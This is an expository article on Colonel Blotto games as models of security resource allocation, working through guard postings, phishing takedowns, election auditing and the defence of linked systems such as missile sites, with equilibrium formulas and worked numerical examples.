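# Blotto games as models of security resource allocation: auditing, phishing defence and command-and-control contests

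## What is a Blotto game, and how does a security problem become one?

A Blotto game, or Colonel Blotto game, is a contest in which two players each divide a fixed budget among several battlefields at the same time, without seeing the other's division. A battlefield can be any place, system or site the players compete over. A budget is the total each player has available to divide, whether troops, money or staff hours. The French mathematician Émile Borel published the first such game in 1921, and military analysts took it up after the Second World War. Economists and computer scientists have since applied it to election campaigns, patent races, missile defence, fraudulent websites and the auditing of votes.

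The operations researchers Beale and Heselden gave a definition of a Blotto game in 1962, which Shubik and Weber (1978) quote in *Systems Defense Games*. Players A and B each distribute their units over K independent battlefields once, without knowing the other's choice. If A sends x<sub>k</sub> units to the kth battlefield and B sends y<sub>k</sub>, then B pays A an amount P<sub>k</sub>(x<sub>k</sub>, y<sub>k</sub>), which may be negative. The payoff of the whole game is the sum of these amounts. The battlefields are linked only because a unit sent to one cannot also be sent to another.

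The definition leaves open how the forces at a battlefield determine the outcome there, so the game also needs a contest rule. Under the classic game's winner-take-all rule, the side with more resources at a battlefield is certain to win it, however small the margin. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, call this the auction rule and compare it with a lottery rule, under which a side's chance of winning equals its share of the resources committed there. A side with three units against one wins for certain under the auction rule and with probability 3/4 under the lottery rule. Unspent resources are also worth nothing in the classic game, so neither player has a reason to hold any back.

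Winner-take-all also needs a rule for ties. Some authors give a tied battlefield to nobody, some decide it by coin toss, and some award it to the defender. The choice matters a good deal in small games.

*Colonel Richard's Game* (Grometstein and Shoham, 1989) gives an example with four mountain passes, where Colonel Blotto commands 4 units and his opponent, Captain Kije, commands 3. Each side gains a point for every pass it holds and loses a point for every pass the other side holds, and tied passes don't count. If Blotto sends 2, 1, 1 and 0 units to the four passes and Kije sends 1, 0, 2 and 0, Blotto takes the first two passes, Kije takes the third, and the fourth stays empty, so Blotto scores +1 and Kije −1.

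Those scores add to zero, as they would for any other pair of divisions, so the game is zero-sum. If the players instead counted the passes they won, and every pass went to one of them, their scores would always add to four. Both versions are constant-sum games, in which any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other.

Each specific way of dividing a budget is a pure strategy. Blotto has 35 of them here and Kije has 20, so a full table of the game holds 700 scores. In a larger game, a player with 100 units and ten battlefields has more than four trillion pure strategies. A mixed strategy is a random choice among pure strategies with stated probabilities. A player has reason to randomise because an opponent can exploit a fixed choice, as Behnezhad, Blum and colleagues (2018) note in *From Battlefields to Elections*. A very small game is enough to show this.

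### Two guards for three sites

A defender has two guards and three equally valuable sites. An attacker has one unit, so it can attack only one site. Ties go to the defender, so one guard is enough to hold a site. The table shows the outcomes for four of the defender's six possible postings. The other two also put both guards at one site.

| Guards at sites 1, 2, 3 | Attack on site 1 | Attack on site 2 | Attack on site 3 |
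|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | held | held | lost |
| 1, 0, 1 | held | lost | held |
| 0, 1, 1 | lost | held | held |
| 2, 0, 0 | held | lost | lost |

Every row contains at least one loss for the defender, so if the defender always uses the same posting and the attacker learns it, the attacker is certain to take a site. Putting both guards at one site makes this worse, because it leaves a second site unguarded.

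If the defender draws one of the first three postings at random, each with probability 1/3, every site is empty one time in three, so an attack on any of them succeeds with probability 1/3. The attacker can do no better even by knowing the whole scheme, including the probabilities, so the defender only has to keep the result of the day's draw secret.

The defender cannot push the attacker's chance of success below 1/3. If the attacker also picks a site at random, each with probability 1/3, the attack succeeds at least a third of the time whatever the defender does, because two guards always leave at least one of the three sites empty. Since the defender can hold the attacker to 1/3, neither side can guarantee itself a better result. Grometstein and Shoham state the general test for zero-sum games: when one side's guarantee matches the other's, both strategies are optimal and the common figure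 is the value of the game.

The two random schemes form an equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. A maxmin strategy is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against the worst the opponent can do. The defender's random draw is a maxmin strategy because it keeps 2⅔ sites on average against any attack, and no other strategy guarantees more. In constant-sum games such as this one, each player's equilibrium strategy is also a maxmin strategy.

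The defender has no other optimal scheme, either. With two guards, the three sites' chances of being empty must add up to at least 1. If any site's chance is below 1/3, another site's must be above 1/3, and the attacker goes there. So the defender must leave each site empty exactly a third of the time and never put both guards at the same site.

Each extra guard, up to three, lowers the attacker's chance of success by 1/3. The attacker always succeeds against no guards, and the chance falls to 2/3 against one and 1/3 against two. With three, the defender can post one guard at every target and no longer needs to randomise. Shubik and Weber call this last kind of case correct but trivial, because a defender who can outmatch the attacker at every target at once has a good pure strategy.

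But all of this depends on the tie rule. If ties go to the attacker instead, a site needs two guards to hold it, so two guards protect only one site and the attacker's chance doubles to 2/3. A third guard adds nothing. If a coin toss settles ties, the attacker's chance against two guards is also 2/3. The tie rule represents a physical fact, such as whether a guard stops an intruder of equal strength, so a modeller has to get it from the site rather than from the mathematics.

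### From Borel to the military papers

Borel's own example was a problem of defence in which two sides with equal forces contest three points, one as defender and the other as aggressor. (Historians of the game usually cite his 1921 note, though Shubik and Weber credit the example to a 1938 work.) A fixed division fails here too. If the defender puts a third of the forces at each point, an aggressor who knows this can put half at each of two points and take both. Against any fixed division, the aggressor can send fewer forces than the defender to the defender's strongest point and outnumber the defender at the other two.

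Young (1978) explains in *A Tactical Lobbying Game* that the aggressor may aim either to capture as many points as possible on average or to have the best chance of capturing a majority. With three points and equal forces, the two aims are nearly equivalent. Neither side can outnumber the other everywhere, so, ties aside, each captures either one point or two. The average number captured is then 1 plus the probability of capturing two, so the average and the chance of a majority rise together.

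With five points, two sides can capture the same number on average but differ in how often they hold a majority. A side that always captures three always holds a majority, while a side that captures four half the time and two the other half has the same average but holds a majority only half the time. Whether a defender should care about the average or the probability of winning comes up again with elections.

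The first general solutions came from Gross and Wagner (1950), in *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force. In their game, Colonel Blotto and an enemy divide their forces as finely as they like among hills of different values. The side with more force at a hill gains its value, the other side loses as much, and neither gains or loses in a tie. Gross and Wagner solved the game for two hills with forces of any size. When the two sides have equal forces, they also solved it for three hills and for any larger number of equally valuable hills. If one of three hills is worth more than the other two together, Blotto sends his whole force there.

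In their solution for three equal hills, Blotto draws an equilateral triangle, inscribes a circle in it and raises a hemisphere on the circle. He picks a point at random on the surface of the hemisphere, drops it straight down onto the triangle, and divides his forces in proportion to its distances from the three sides. This makes the force at any one hill equally likely to be any amount between zero and two thirds of the budget.

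This works because an enemy with an equal budget cannot expect to capture more than half of the three hills, however the enemy divides it. An enemy who puts a share y of the budget on a hill outnumbers Blotto there with probability 3y/2, or with certainty once y passes 2/3, so the probability is never more than 3y/2. The enemy's three shares add up to 1, so the expected number of hills the enemy captures is at most 3/2. Since the game is symmetric, Blotto cannot expect to do better than break even against an enemy who plays the same way.

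The hemisphere is one of many constructions that produce an even spread at each hill. Gross and Wagner found others built from hexagons, and Weinstein (2012), in *Two notes on the blotto game*, described an even simpler one. Most security problems have unequal budgets. The equilibrium for unequal budgets on any number of equal battlefields was not known until Brian Roberson worked it out in 2006.

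Grometstein and Shoham trace the name Colonel Blotto to Hubert Phillips's 1933 puzzle book, *The Week-End Problems Book*, in which Blotto has four units to send against four mountain fortresses that three hostile units hold in an unknown arrangement. The statistician John Tukey introduced the problem to academic journals in 1949 with a short paper, "A Problem of Strategy". Blackett followed with papers on Blotto games in 1954 and 1958, and Beale and Heselden published an approximate method of solving them in 1962. Shubik and Weber describe the games in this literature as a class of assignment games with military uses, in which players assign a given number of units to a set of targets and the total payoff is the sum of the payoffs at each target.

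Tukey and his successors generalised only the first of Borel's aims. Young studied the second, using a model in which two lobbyists with equal budgets bid for legislators' votes, and found that an equilibrium may not exist even in mixed strategies. In his simplest case there are three voters, and a bill passes if voter 1 and at least one of the others support it. Both lobbyists want to spend almost their whole budget on voter 1, but no amount short of the whole budget is best. A seemingly small change of aim can therefore leave an analyst with no equilibrium to compute.

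### Security problems in Blotto form

Modelling a security problem as a Blotto game means specifying the two players, the resources they divide, the battlefields where they compete, the rule that decides each battlefield and how the results combine. In *Resource Allocation in Strategic Adversarial Interactions*, Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2026) give the example of an operator protecting a factory network with 25 process control loops and 15 intrusion detection sensors. The loops are natural battlefields, and the sensors are a natural budget. The operator cannot rank the loops by importance and assign sensors from the top down, because an attacker who expects this will target loops lower on the list.

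Benkő, Parti and Biczók (2026), in *Cybercrime and Prevention*, extend the game to social engineering, the deception of employees into handing over money or information. An institution that spends heavily on technical defences can still be vulnerable to an attacker who persuades an employee, so it has to divide its security budget between technology and staff.

Three applications have fuller models. The first, by Shubik and Weber, has a defender protecting the nodes of a system such as a telephone network, an early-warning network or a power grid. A characteristic function, v(S), gives the system's worth when exactly the nodes in the set S survive.

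*Colonel Blotto in the Phishing War* (Chia and Chuang, 2011) models phishing, in which fraudsters set up imitation websites to collect passwords and card details, as a Blotto game. Each battlefield is a phish, meaning one phishing site that targets one brand. The fraudsters compete with a takedown company, which banks and brands pay to have such sites removed, over how long each phish stays online. *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing* (Moore and Clayton, 2007) explains that this time matters because the fraudsters keep collecting the details of everyone the site fools until a hosting provider removes it.

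Behnezhad and colleagues start with a US presidential election, which is a Blotto game between two candidates who divide money and staff among the states. In their auditing game, a hacker then tries to change the winner by altering results in some states, while an auditor can inspect only a limited number of states.

| | Shubik and Weber: a linked system | Chia and Chuang: phishing | Behnezhad and colleagues: election audits |
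|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Defender and attacker | Takedown company and phisher | Auditor and hacker |
| Resource | Military forces, such as troops or missiles | Effort spent on removing sites or on keeping them up | Audits for the auditor; for the hacker, the choice of states to alter |
| Battlefield | One target, or node, in the system | One phish | One state, with its electoral votes |
| Winning a battlefield | The target survives the attack, or the attacker destroys it | The company removes the phish early, or the phish stays online | The auditor inspects an altered state, or the alteration goes unseen |
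| Winning overall | The defender wants the surviving targets to be worth as much as possible, as v(S) measures it; the attacker wants the opposite | The company wants short-lived phishes, the phisher long-lived ones | The hacker gets the votes of all the altered states, or nothing if caught; the auditor gets the rest of the electoral votes |

All three games differ slightly from the one Beale and Heselden defined. In the command-and-control game, Shubik and Weber do not simply add up the battlefield payoffs, because a network may keep working after it loses one node but stop after it loses two. They also let chance affect the contest at each target. In the phishing game, the attacker creates the battlefields and so chooses how many there are. The auditing game is still constant-sum, because the two players' payoffs always add up to the total number of electoral votes, but its battlefields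 are not independent. A hacker who alters the results in five states and is audited in one of them loses the votes of all five.

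## How do a weak attacker and a strong defender divide their resources?

All three of these models modify the plain winner-take-all game, so it helps to know first how much a bigger budget helps in that game. Roberson's 2006 solution covers any number n of equally valuable battlefields. Let Rs be the stronger side's budget and Rw the weaker side's. Both sides can divide their budgets as finely as they like, each wants to win as many battlefields as possible on average, and ties go to the stronger side. In the examples below, the defender is the stronger side, but the mathematics is the same if the attacker is stronger.

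### One battlefield first, then all of them

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so a player's expected score can be worked out one battlefield at a time. The expected result at each battlefield depends only on how likely each side is to send each possible amount there, not on what either side sends elsewhere on the same occasion. In his doctoral thesis, *The Colonel Blotto game with applications to the economic, military and political sciences*, Roberson used this to split the problem into two steps. The first is to find the probability distribution of each side's commitment to a single battlefield, and the second is to join each side's n distributions into one random division that never exceeds its budget.

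Suppose the budgets are fairly close and the strong side's commitment to each battlefield is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 2Rs/n. The average commitment is then Rs/n, which matches its budget of Rs across n battlefields. If the weak side sends an amount y within that range, it wins with probability y divided by 2Rs/n. Each unit adds the same chance of winning wherever it goes, so with its whole budget the weak side wins at most nRw/(2Rs) battlefields on average, a share of Rw/(2Rs).

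The weak side can secure a share of Rw/(2Rs). It leaves each battlefield empty with probability 1 − Rw/Rs, and otherwise draws an amount from the same range as the strong side. It therefore fights at each battlefield with probability Rw/Rs, and wins half the time when it does. The strong side cannot reduce this share by moving forces around, because each unit adds the same chance of winning wherever it is sent.

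Kovenock and Roberson compare this contest to a set of separate all-pay auctions, in which every bidder pays their bid whether they win or lose. The players behave as if each unit of resources had a price, because a unit used at one battlefield can't be used at another.

The second step is harder because a side that drew its n amounts independently would often overspend. For example, with three battlefields and equal budgets, three independent draws from 0 to two thirds of the budget add up to more than the budget half the time. Bichler and Ghosh (2026), in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games*, point out that any valid way of joining the amounts must spend exactly the full budget on every draw, because spending averages the full budget and can never exceed it.

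Some sets of amounts cannot be joined this way. *An Algorithmic Solution to the Blotto Game using Multi-marginal Couplings* (Perchet, Rigollet and Le Gouic, 2022) gives the example of three amounts that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Their total averages 1.5, but it is always a whole number, so it can never equal 1.5.

Gross and Wagner's hemisphere gives a way to combine the distributions of forces on individual battlefields so that every allocation meets the budget, but it covers only three equal battlefields and equal budgets. Roberson had to prove that such a combination exists when the budgets differ. Some earlier work avoided this problem by requiring players to meet their budgets only on average, a version of the game now called General Lotto. In *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game*, Boix-Adserà, Edelman and Jayanti (2020) judge General Lotto a good approximation to Colonel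 Blotto when there are many battlefields, but a poor one when there are few.

### How the answer depends on the budget ratio

The scheme above does not work when Rw/Rs is below 2/n. In that range 2Rs/n is larger than Rw, so the weak side would sometimes have to send more to one battlefield than it has. The strong side never needs to send more than Rw to any battlefield, because that amount is certain to hold it.

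In the table, "any amount" means that every amount in the range is equally likely.

| Rw/Rs | Weak side at each battlefield | Strong side at each battlefield | Share the weak side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/n to 1 | Nothing with probability 1 − Rw/Rs; otherwise any amount from 0 to 2Rs/n | Any amount from 0 to 2Rs/n | Rw/(2Rs) |
| 1/(n−1) to 2/n | Nothing with probability 1 − 2/n; otherwise any amount from 0 to Rw | Exactly Rw with probability 2Rs/(nRw) − 1; otherwise any amount from 0 to Rw | 2/n − 2Rs/(n²Rw) |
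| Between 1/n and 1/(n−1) | Irregular | Irregular | From 1/n² up to 2/n² |
| 1/n or less | Makes no difference | At least Rw | 0 |

The formulas in the second row come from a correction to the 2006 paper, Roberson (2010), in *Errata*. In this range, the strong side has several possible equilibrium distributions, though the original theorem treated one of them as the only one. A defender therefore has some freedom in choosing a scheme, but the average result is the same in every equilibrium. The first two formulas agree at a ratio of 2/n, where both give the weak side a share of 1/n.

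Multiplying the formula in the second row by n gives the expected number of battlefields the weak side wins, 2 − 2Rs/(nRw). This is also the probability that the strong side has *not* locked down a given battlefield. The weak side could get this result by sending everything to one battlefield, since it would win there unless the strong side had locked it down.

With ten battlefields, the irregular range covers only strong-side budgets between nine and ten times Rw. The strong side can then lock down nine battlefields but not the tenth, so a weak side that sends everything to a random battlefield wins it at least one time in ten, or at least 1% of the battlefields on average. If the strong side has at least 9.5 times Rw, it can hold the weak side to this 1% by locking down nine battlefields at random and sending the rest, at least half of Rw, to the tenth. The weak side can then send enough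 to beat that remainder to only one battlefield at a time. As the strong side's budget falls from 9.5 to 9 times Rw, the weak side's share rises in steps to 2%.

### Ten sites and an eightfold advantage

Suppose an attacker has one unit and a defender has eight, and they compete over ten equally valuable sites. The ratio of their resources, 1/8, lies between 1/9 and 2/10, so the second row of the table applies. The attacker abandons each site with probability 0.8. The defender locks down each site with probability 0.6 and otherwise sends any amount from 0 to 1.

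Each side can combine its amounts for individual sites into a full allocation without any geometry. The attacker picks two sites at random and splits its one unit between them at a random point, for example 0.3 and 0.7. The defender picks six sites at random and puts one unit on each. It then pairs up the other four sites and splits one unit within each pair at a random point. The defender therefore always spends exactly eight units, and the amount at each site has the right distribution.

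The defender locks down each of the attacker's two targets with probability 0.6, and the attacker loses at any target that is locked down. Otherwise both sides draw their allocations from the same range and the attacker wins half the time, so its chance of winning each target is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Across both targets it wins 0.4 sites on average, or 4% of the ten sites.

Neither side can do better by changing its allocation. If the attacker sends an amount y to a site, it wins that site with probability 0.4y, so its one unit wins 0.4 sites on average however it splits it. If the defender sends an amount x, up to 1, to a site, it holds that site with probability 0.8 + 0.2x, so its eight units hold 9.6 of the ten sites on average however it splits them within that limit.

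If the defender spread its eight units evenly, each site would have 0.8 units, and an attacker who knew this could take any site by sending its whole unit there. Every fixed plan has this weakness, because eight units are too few to put a full unit at each of the ten sites. Randomising cuts the expected loss from one site to 0.4 of a site.

### More sites, same budgets

The attacker does better if the same two budgets have to stretch over more sites:

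| Sites | Chance the attacker abandons a site | Chance the defender locks it down | Sites the attacker wins on average | Share of all sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Makes no difference | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 9 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 4% |
| 12 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 5.6% |
| 16 | 0.875 | 0 | 1 | 6.25% |
| 32 | 0.875 | 0 | 2 | 6.25% |

The attacker's share of the sites rises as long as adding sites makes the defender give up lockdowns. With 16 sites, the defender has no lockdowns left. It arranges the sites in eight pairs and splits one unit within each, and the attacker wins half of its two fights, or one sixteenth of the sites. With 32 sites, each pair gets half a unit. The attacker fights at four sites with smaller forces and again wins half, so its share is still one sixteenth.

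Whether the levelling-off helps the defender depends on whether the extra sites add value or only divide what is already there. If a company splits one database over 32 servers instead of 16, the attacker still gets 6.25% of the data on average. If the company instead opens 16 new branches, each as valuable as the old ones, the attacker wins two branches on average instead of one. A weak enough side therefore has a reason to create battlefields if it can, as Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson (2010) found in *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality*.

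### Full coverage against guerrilla attacks

The strong side sends some resources to every battlefield, in random amounts, which Kovenock and Roberson call "stochastic complete coverage". The weak side uses what they call "guerrilla warfare". It gives up most battlefields and concentrates on a few picked at random, so that it can match the strong side there.

A lack of recent attacks on a site is therefore weak evidence that it will not be attacked next. In the ten-site example, the attacker picks its targets at random and ignores each site four times out of five. Moving forces away from sites with no recent attacks would only make the defence easier to predict.

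The formulas also show how the attacker's wins fall as the defender spends more. With ten sites and equal budgets, the attacker wins half of the sites. This falls to 25% if the defender has twice the attacker's budget, and to 10% at five times. Up to that point, each extra unit (an amount equal to the attacker's budget) reduces the loss by less than the one before. From five to nine units, each extra unit cuts the loss by two percentage points, because the defender can now use it for lockdowns. The loss is 2% at nine units and zero at ten. A defender who is already far ahead may therefore have good reason to keep spending, at least if they can afford ten units.

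When the attacker has the larger budget, the defender should use the weaker side's strategy. If a small firm has at least eight equal sites to protect and its opponent has four times its budget, it should leave each site undefended with probability 3/4 and concentrate its budget on the rest. It then keeps an eighth of its sites on average. If it instead spread its budget evenly across all the sites, an opponent who expected this would take every one.

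The guerrilla pattern comes from the winner-take-all rule. Kovenock and Roberson report a 1958 result by Friedman that under the lottery rule, neither side randomises. Each spreads its budget across the battlefields in proportion to their values. An attacker with one unit against the defender's eight then wins a ninth of the total value, about 11%, however many battlefields there are.

The outcome also depends on whether units can be split. In the earlier game with two guards and three sites, the attacker had one indivisible unit and won a third of a site on average. If both sides could split their units, Roberson's formula would give the attacker two thirds of a site, because it could then threaten two sites at once. *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (Dziubiński, 2025) solves many games with indivisible units and unequal budgets, but leaves a gap where the weak side has slightly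 more units in total than the strong side can place at each site. A game with eighty guards, ten intruders and ten sites falls into this gap. A computer can solve this game, but no general formula covers it.

### When some battlefields are worth more than others

Most defenders protect sites that differ in value. Gross and Wagner found the first solutions for unequal values when both sides have equal budgets. Thomas's *N-Dimensional Blotto Game with Asymmetric Battlefield Values* later added a geometric method for constructing such solutions. The case where both values and budgets are unequal took much longer to solve.

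In *The Heterogeneous Colonel Blotto Game*, Schwartz, Loiseau and Sastry solved a first class of such games by grouping battlefields of the same value. Each side gives every group a fixed part of its budget, in proportion to the group's total value, and then randomises within the group as Roberson's players do. The weak side again wins Rw/(2Rs), here as a share of the total value. The solution requires Rw/Rs to be above 2/n in every group, where n is the number of battlefields in the group. There must therefore be at least three battlefields of each value, or at least 17 if the attacker has an eighth of the defender's budget.

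Perchet and colleagues replaced this with a much looser condition. Roberson's pattern still holds exactly when no single battlefield is worth more than Rw/(2Rs) of the total value. When Rw/Rs is 1/8, the limit is 6.25%. A company with four sites worth 6% each and sixteen worth 4.75% each would meet this condition, although neither group is large enough for the earlier theorem.

In this solution, the defender's average allocation to a site is its budget times the site's share of the total value. With eight units, that makes 0.48 units at each of the four larger sites and 0.38 at each of the others. The attacker still abandons every site with probability 1 − Rw/Rs, whatever the site is worth, but when it does attack, it sends more to the larger sites. It doesn't attack the larger sites more often because the defender's heavier protection there cancels out their extra value.

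The condition fails for many realistic targets. If a customer database makes up 30% of the value of everything a company protects, the pattern holds only against attackers with at least 60% of the company's budget. To follow the pattern, a weaker attacker would sometimes have to send more than its whole budget to the database. The same obstacle produced the second range in Roberson's solution. Roberson solved that range for equal values, but there is no general formula for unequal values. Bichler and Ghosh provide an algorithm that approximates an equilibrium as closely as the user likes, for any budgets and values.

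The defender can limit its expected loss even without an exact solution. The joining condition that Perchet and colleagues proved applies to each side separately, and the stronger side can meet it as long as no battlefield is worth more than half the total. The company with the 30% database can therefore still use the proportional scheme, which limits any attacker's expected winnings to Rw/(2Rs) of the value. If the attacker has an eighth of the company's budget, the company can expect to lose at most 6.25% of the value. It may be able to do better, as the defender of ten equal sites does by holding the loss to 4%.

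These results assume that both sides put the same value on each battlefield. But a thief may value customer records at their resale price, while the company counts the fines and lost business that would follow a leak. The game is then no longer constant-sum. *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games* (2015) analyses this case. The game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, so even a defender who knows both budgets and both sets of values may be unable to calculate a single expected loss.

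## How should forces be divided among targets that work as one system?

In the games solved so far, the defender's result is the total value of the sites that survive. That suits a chain of shops, where robbing two equally valuable branches does twice the damage of robbing one, but not the telephone, power, early-warning and command networks that Shubik and Weber had in mind. Operators can reroute messages or power around the first few failures, so a node has no fixed value: losing the first may do almost no damage, while losing the third may disable the whole network.

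Shubik and Weber's extreme case is a network of doomsday devices, where one surviving device is as good as all of them. They wrote their paper under a US Office of Naval Research contract, and the journal version appeared in 1981.

### The worth of what survives

The characteristic function v(S) avoids this problem by assigning a worth to each set S of surviving targets instead of to each target. For the doomsday devices, v(S) is 1 if at least one device survives. For a network that either works or fails, v(S) is 1 if the surviving targets keep it working and 0 otherwise.

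Their worked example has three sites that house anti-ballistic missiles. Site 1 has the fewest missiles and site 3 the most. Any two sites make an adequate defence, all three make a better one, and a single site is useless:

| Surviving sites | Worth of the system |
|---|---|
| None, or only one | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4 |

No set of values for the individual sites adds up to the values in this table. Values of 0, 1 and 2 for the three sites would fit all three pairs, but they would make the full system worth 3 instead of 4, and site 3 worth 2 on its own instead of 0.

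The defender wants to maximise the expected worth of the surviving system. This is the sum, over every possible set S of surviving targets, of the set's worth v(S) multiplied by the probability that exactly those targets survive. That probability is the product of the survival chances of the targets in S and the destruction chances of all the others. If each of the three missile sites survives with probability 1/2, each of the eight possible sets has probability 1/8, so the expected worth is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/8 = 1.25. If v(S) were just the sum of the individual targets' values, the expected worth would be the ordinary Blotto payoff.

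### How forces decide a single target

The survival chances depend on the forces that meet at each target. If the defender sends x and the attacker sends y, the target survives with probability

f(x, y) = γx<sup>m</sup> / (γx<sup>m</sup> + (1 − γ)y<sup>m</sup>).

The number γ is the target's hardness, the probability that it survives when both sides commit equal forces. The exponent m sets how strongly a difference in forces affects the outcome. When m is 1 and γ is 1/2, the odds simply follow the forces, as in the lottery rule. As m grows, the larger force becomes certain to win. The table shows the chance that a target of hardness 1/2 survives:

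| m | Defender has 10% more force | Defender has twice the force |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.2% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 59% |
| 1 | 52% | 67% |
| 2 | 55% | 80% |
| 4 | 59% | 94% |
| 10 | 72% | 99.9% |

Hardness multiplies the defender's force. At a target with hardness 0.9, an attacker needs nine times the defender's force for an even chance if m is 1, but only three times if m is 2.

Shubik and Weber treat the form of this function as an empirical matter that depends on the type of target, the forces and their morale. They knew of no critical survey of battle models that would settle it. They also doubt that numbers alone decide battles, because the sizes of winning and losing armies in major battles do not appear to support Napoleon's dictum that God sides with the strongest battalion. This is a reason to take moderate values of m seriously, but it does not establish the value of m for a missile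 site or a power station.

### What one target adds

The marginal worth of a target in a linked system is the difference its survival makes to the system's worth, which depends on which other targets survive. Site 3 adds nothing if both other sites are lost, 2 if only site 1 survives, and 3 if only site 2 survives. If both survive, it also adds 3, raising the system's worth from 1 to 4.

A single figure for site 3 must combine these four cases, each with some weight. The Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf proposed in 1965 for voting bodies, weights them equally, as if each of the other sites independently had a 50% chance of surviving. Site 3's Banzhaf value is therefore (0 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2. The same calculation gives 1 for site 1 and 3/2 for site 2.

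The Shapley value, from 1953, instead averages what a site adds when the sites join the system one at a time in a random order. Site 3 joins first in two of the six orders and adds nothing. It joins second in two more, adding 2 after site 1 and 3 after site 2, and joins last in the other two, adding 3 each time. Its average is 11/6, against 5/6 for site 1 and 8/6 for site 2. Shapley values always add up to the worth of the full system, which here is 4. *InfluenceNet* (2025) explains that the Banzhaf value takes every coalition to be equally likely, while the Shapley value takes every ordering to be equally likely.

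Both belong to a wider family. Suppose each of the other targets survives with probability t, independently of the rest. A target's average marginal worth is then its t-value. The Banzhaf value is the t-value at t = 1/2, and the Shapley value is the average of the t-values over all t from 0 to 1. For the missile sites, the choice of weighting changes each site's share of the total as follows:

| Weighting | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
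|---|---|---|---|
| t close to 0 | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| t = 1/2 (Banzhaf) | 22% | 33% | 44% |
| All orders equally likely (Shapley) | 21% | 33% | 46% |
| t close to 1 | 17% | 33% | 50% |

When nearly every site survives, each site's share of the forces follows the value the complete system would lose without it, which is 1, 2 or 3. When few sites survive, a site matters mainly because it can complete a working pair, and the weaker sites matter more.

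### A fixed division for both sides

Cooperative game theorists devised these values to share out gains among partners. Shubik and Weber's central result applies them to how two enemies divide their forces among targets, provided the contest rule is the same at every target. If both sides have an optimal fixed division, each must divide its forces in proportion to the t-values, where t = f(A, B) and A and B are the two sides' total forces. These divisions are optimal when m is small enough.

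If a target survives with probability p, adding to the defender's force x there raises p at a rate of m·p(1 − p)/x. Multiplying this rate by the target's marginal worth gives the gain to the whole system. When the defender has divided forces well, the last unit brings the same gain at every target, because otherwise the defender could do better by moving some force. The same condition holds for the attacker, with the attacker's force y in place of x.

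Both conditions hold only if the ratio of x to y is the same at every target, which means it equals A/B. Every target then has the same survival probability, f(A, B). The factor m·p(1 − p) is therefore also the same at every target and cancels, so each side divides its force among the targets in proportion to their marginal worth.

With equal forces and hardness 1/2, every missile site survives with probability 1/2, so the Banzhaf values apply. The marginal worths of 1, 3/2 and 2 add up to 9/2, and each side divides its forces in proportion to them, sending 2/9 to site 1, 3/9 to site 2 and 4/9 to site 3. The game is worth 1.25 to the defender. If v(S) were additive, a target's marginal worth would be its own value, and the division would be the one Friedman found in 1958.

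Neither side randomises here, and neither needs to keep its division secret. The attacker divides its forces in the same proportions as the defender, rather than concentrating on a few targets as the weaker side does under the winner-take-all rule.

How small m must be depends on the system. For the three missile sites, any m up to 1/2 is small enough, whatever the forces and hardnesses. In that range, the second derivatives show that each side's payoff has a single peak against any division by the other, so the point where marginal returns balance is an equilibrium.

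But at such low values of m, the exact division hardly matters, because a contest rule mild enough to guarantee a fixed solution also limits what either side can gain by shifting its forces. Suppose m is 1/2 and the defender sends a third of the forces to each site instead of dividing them optimally. Even if the attacker knows this and responds as well as possible, the expected worth falls only from 1.25 to about 1.23.

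### Why a sharper contest rule destroys it

With a larger m, a division the attacker knows becomes a weakness. If the defender keeps to 2/9, 3/9 and 4/9, an attacker with equal total forces can ignore site 3 and outnumber the defender by 1.8 to 1 at both other sites. Losing both would bring down the system, because site 3 is useless alone.

If m is 1, this plan is worse for the attacker than copying the defender, which holds the expected worth to 1.25. Sites 1 and 2 each survive with probability 0.36, site 3 is safe, and the expected worth rises to 1.66. If m is 2, sites 1 and 2 each survive with probability 0.24, and the expected worth falls to 1.12. The plan does better than copying once m exceeds about 1.75, and at m = 10 it leaves the defender with almost nothing.

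The defender can likewise exploit an attacker whose division of forces is fixed. By giving up site 1, it can outnumber the attacker 9 to 7 at sites 2 and 3, and under the winner-take-all rule it would be certain to keep a system worth 3. Since each side would exploit the other's fixed division, both have to randomise, as in the classic game.

The only escape is to have far more force than the opponent. Under the winner-take-all rule, with ties going to the defender, a defender with 1.5 times the attacker's forces can put half the attacker's budget at each of the three sites. The attacker can then take only one site, and the other two keep the system working. Guaranteeing all three sites takes three times the attacker's forces. Redundancy therefore halves the force needed to keep the system working, though the surviving pair may be worth only 1.

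Few cases between these extremes have been solved. According to Kovenock and Roberson, the winner-take-all contest for a majority of battlefields is largely an open question when there are more than three battlefields. Aghajan, Paarporn and Marden (2023), in *The Defense of Networked Targets in General Lotto games*, solved a different linked system, where v(S) is the number of communication links between surviving nodes. A link survives only if the defender wins the nodes at both ends, and each side must meet its budget only on average.

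Aghajan and colleagues found the exact equilibrium for bipartite networks, whose nodes fall into two groups with links only between the groups. The equilibrium payoffs are the same for every bipartite network, and the defender can guarantee at least that payoff on any other network. Their results suggest that more connected networks are easier to defend, and their simulations with fixed allocations on large random networks show how much the defender relies on randomisation.

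Other work, such as Peter Coughlin's *Pure strategy equilibria in a class of systems defense games* (1992), has stayed with fixed solutions. Such solutions need careful checking, because a division can balance marginal returns and still lose to a large shift of forces, as the attack on sites 1 and 2 does. In *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems* (2012), Kovenock and Roberson showed that a fixed solution Hausken published in 2008 is invalid for much of the range of cases it was meant to cover.

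### Spending on stronger targets

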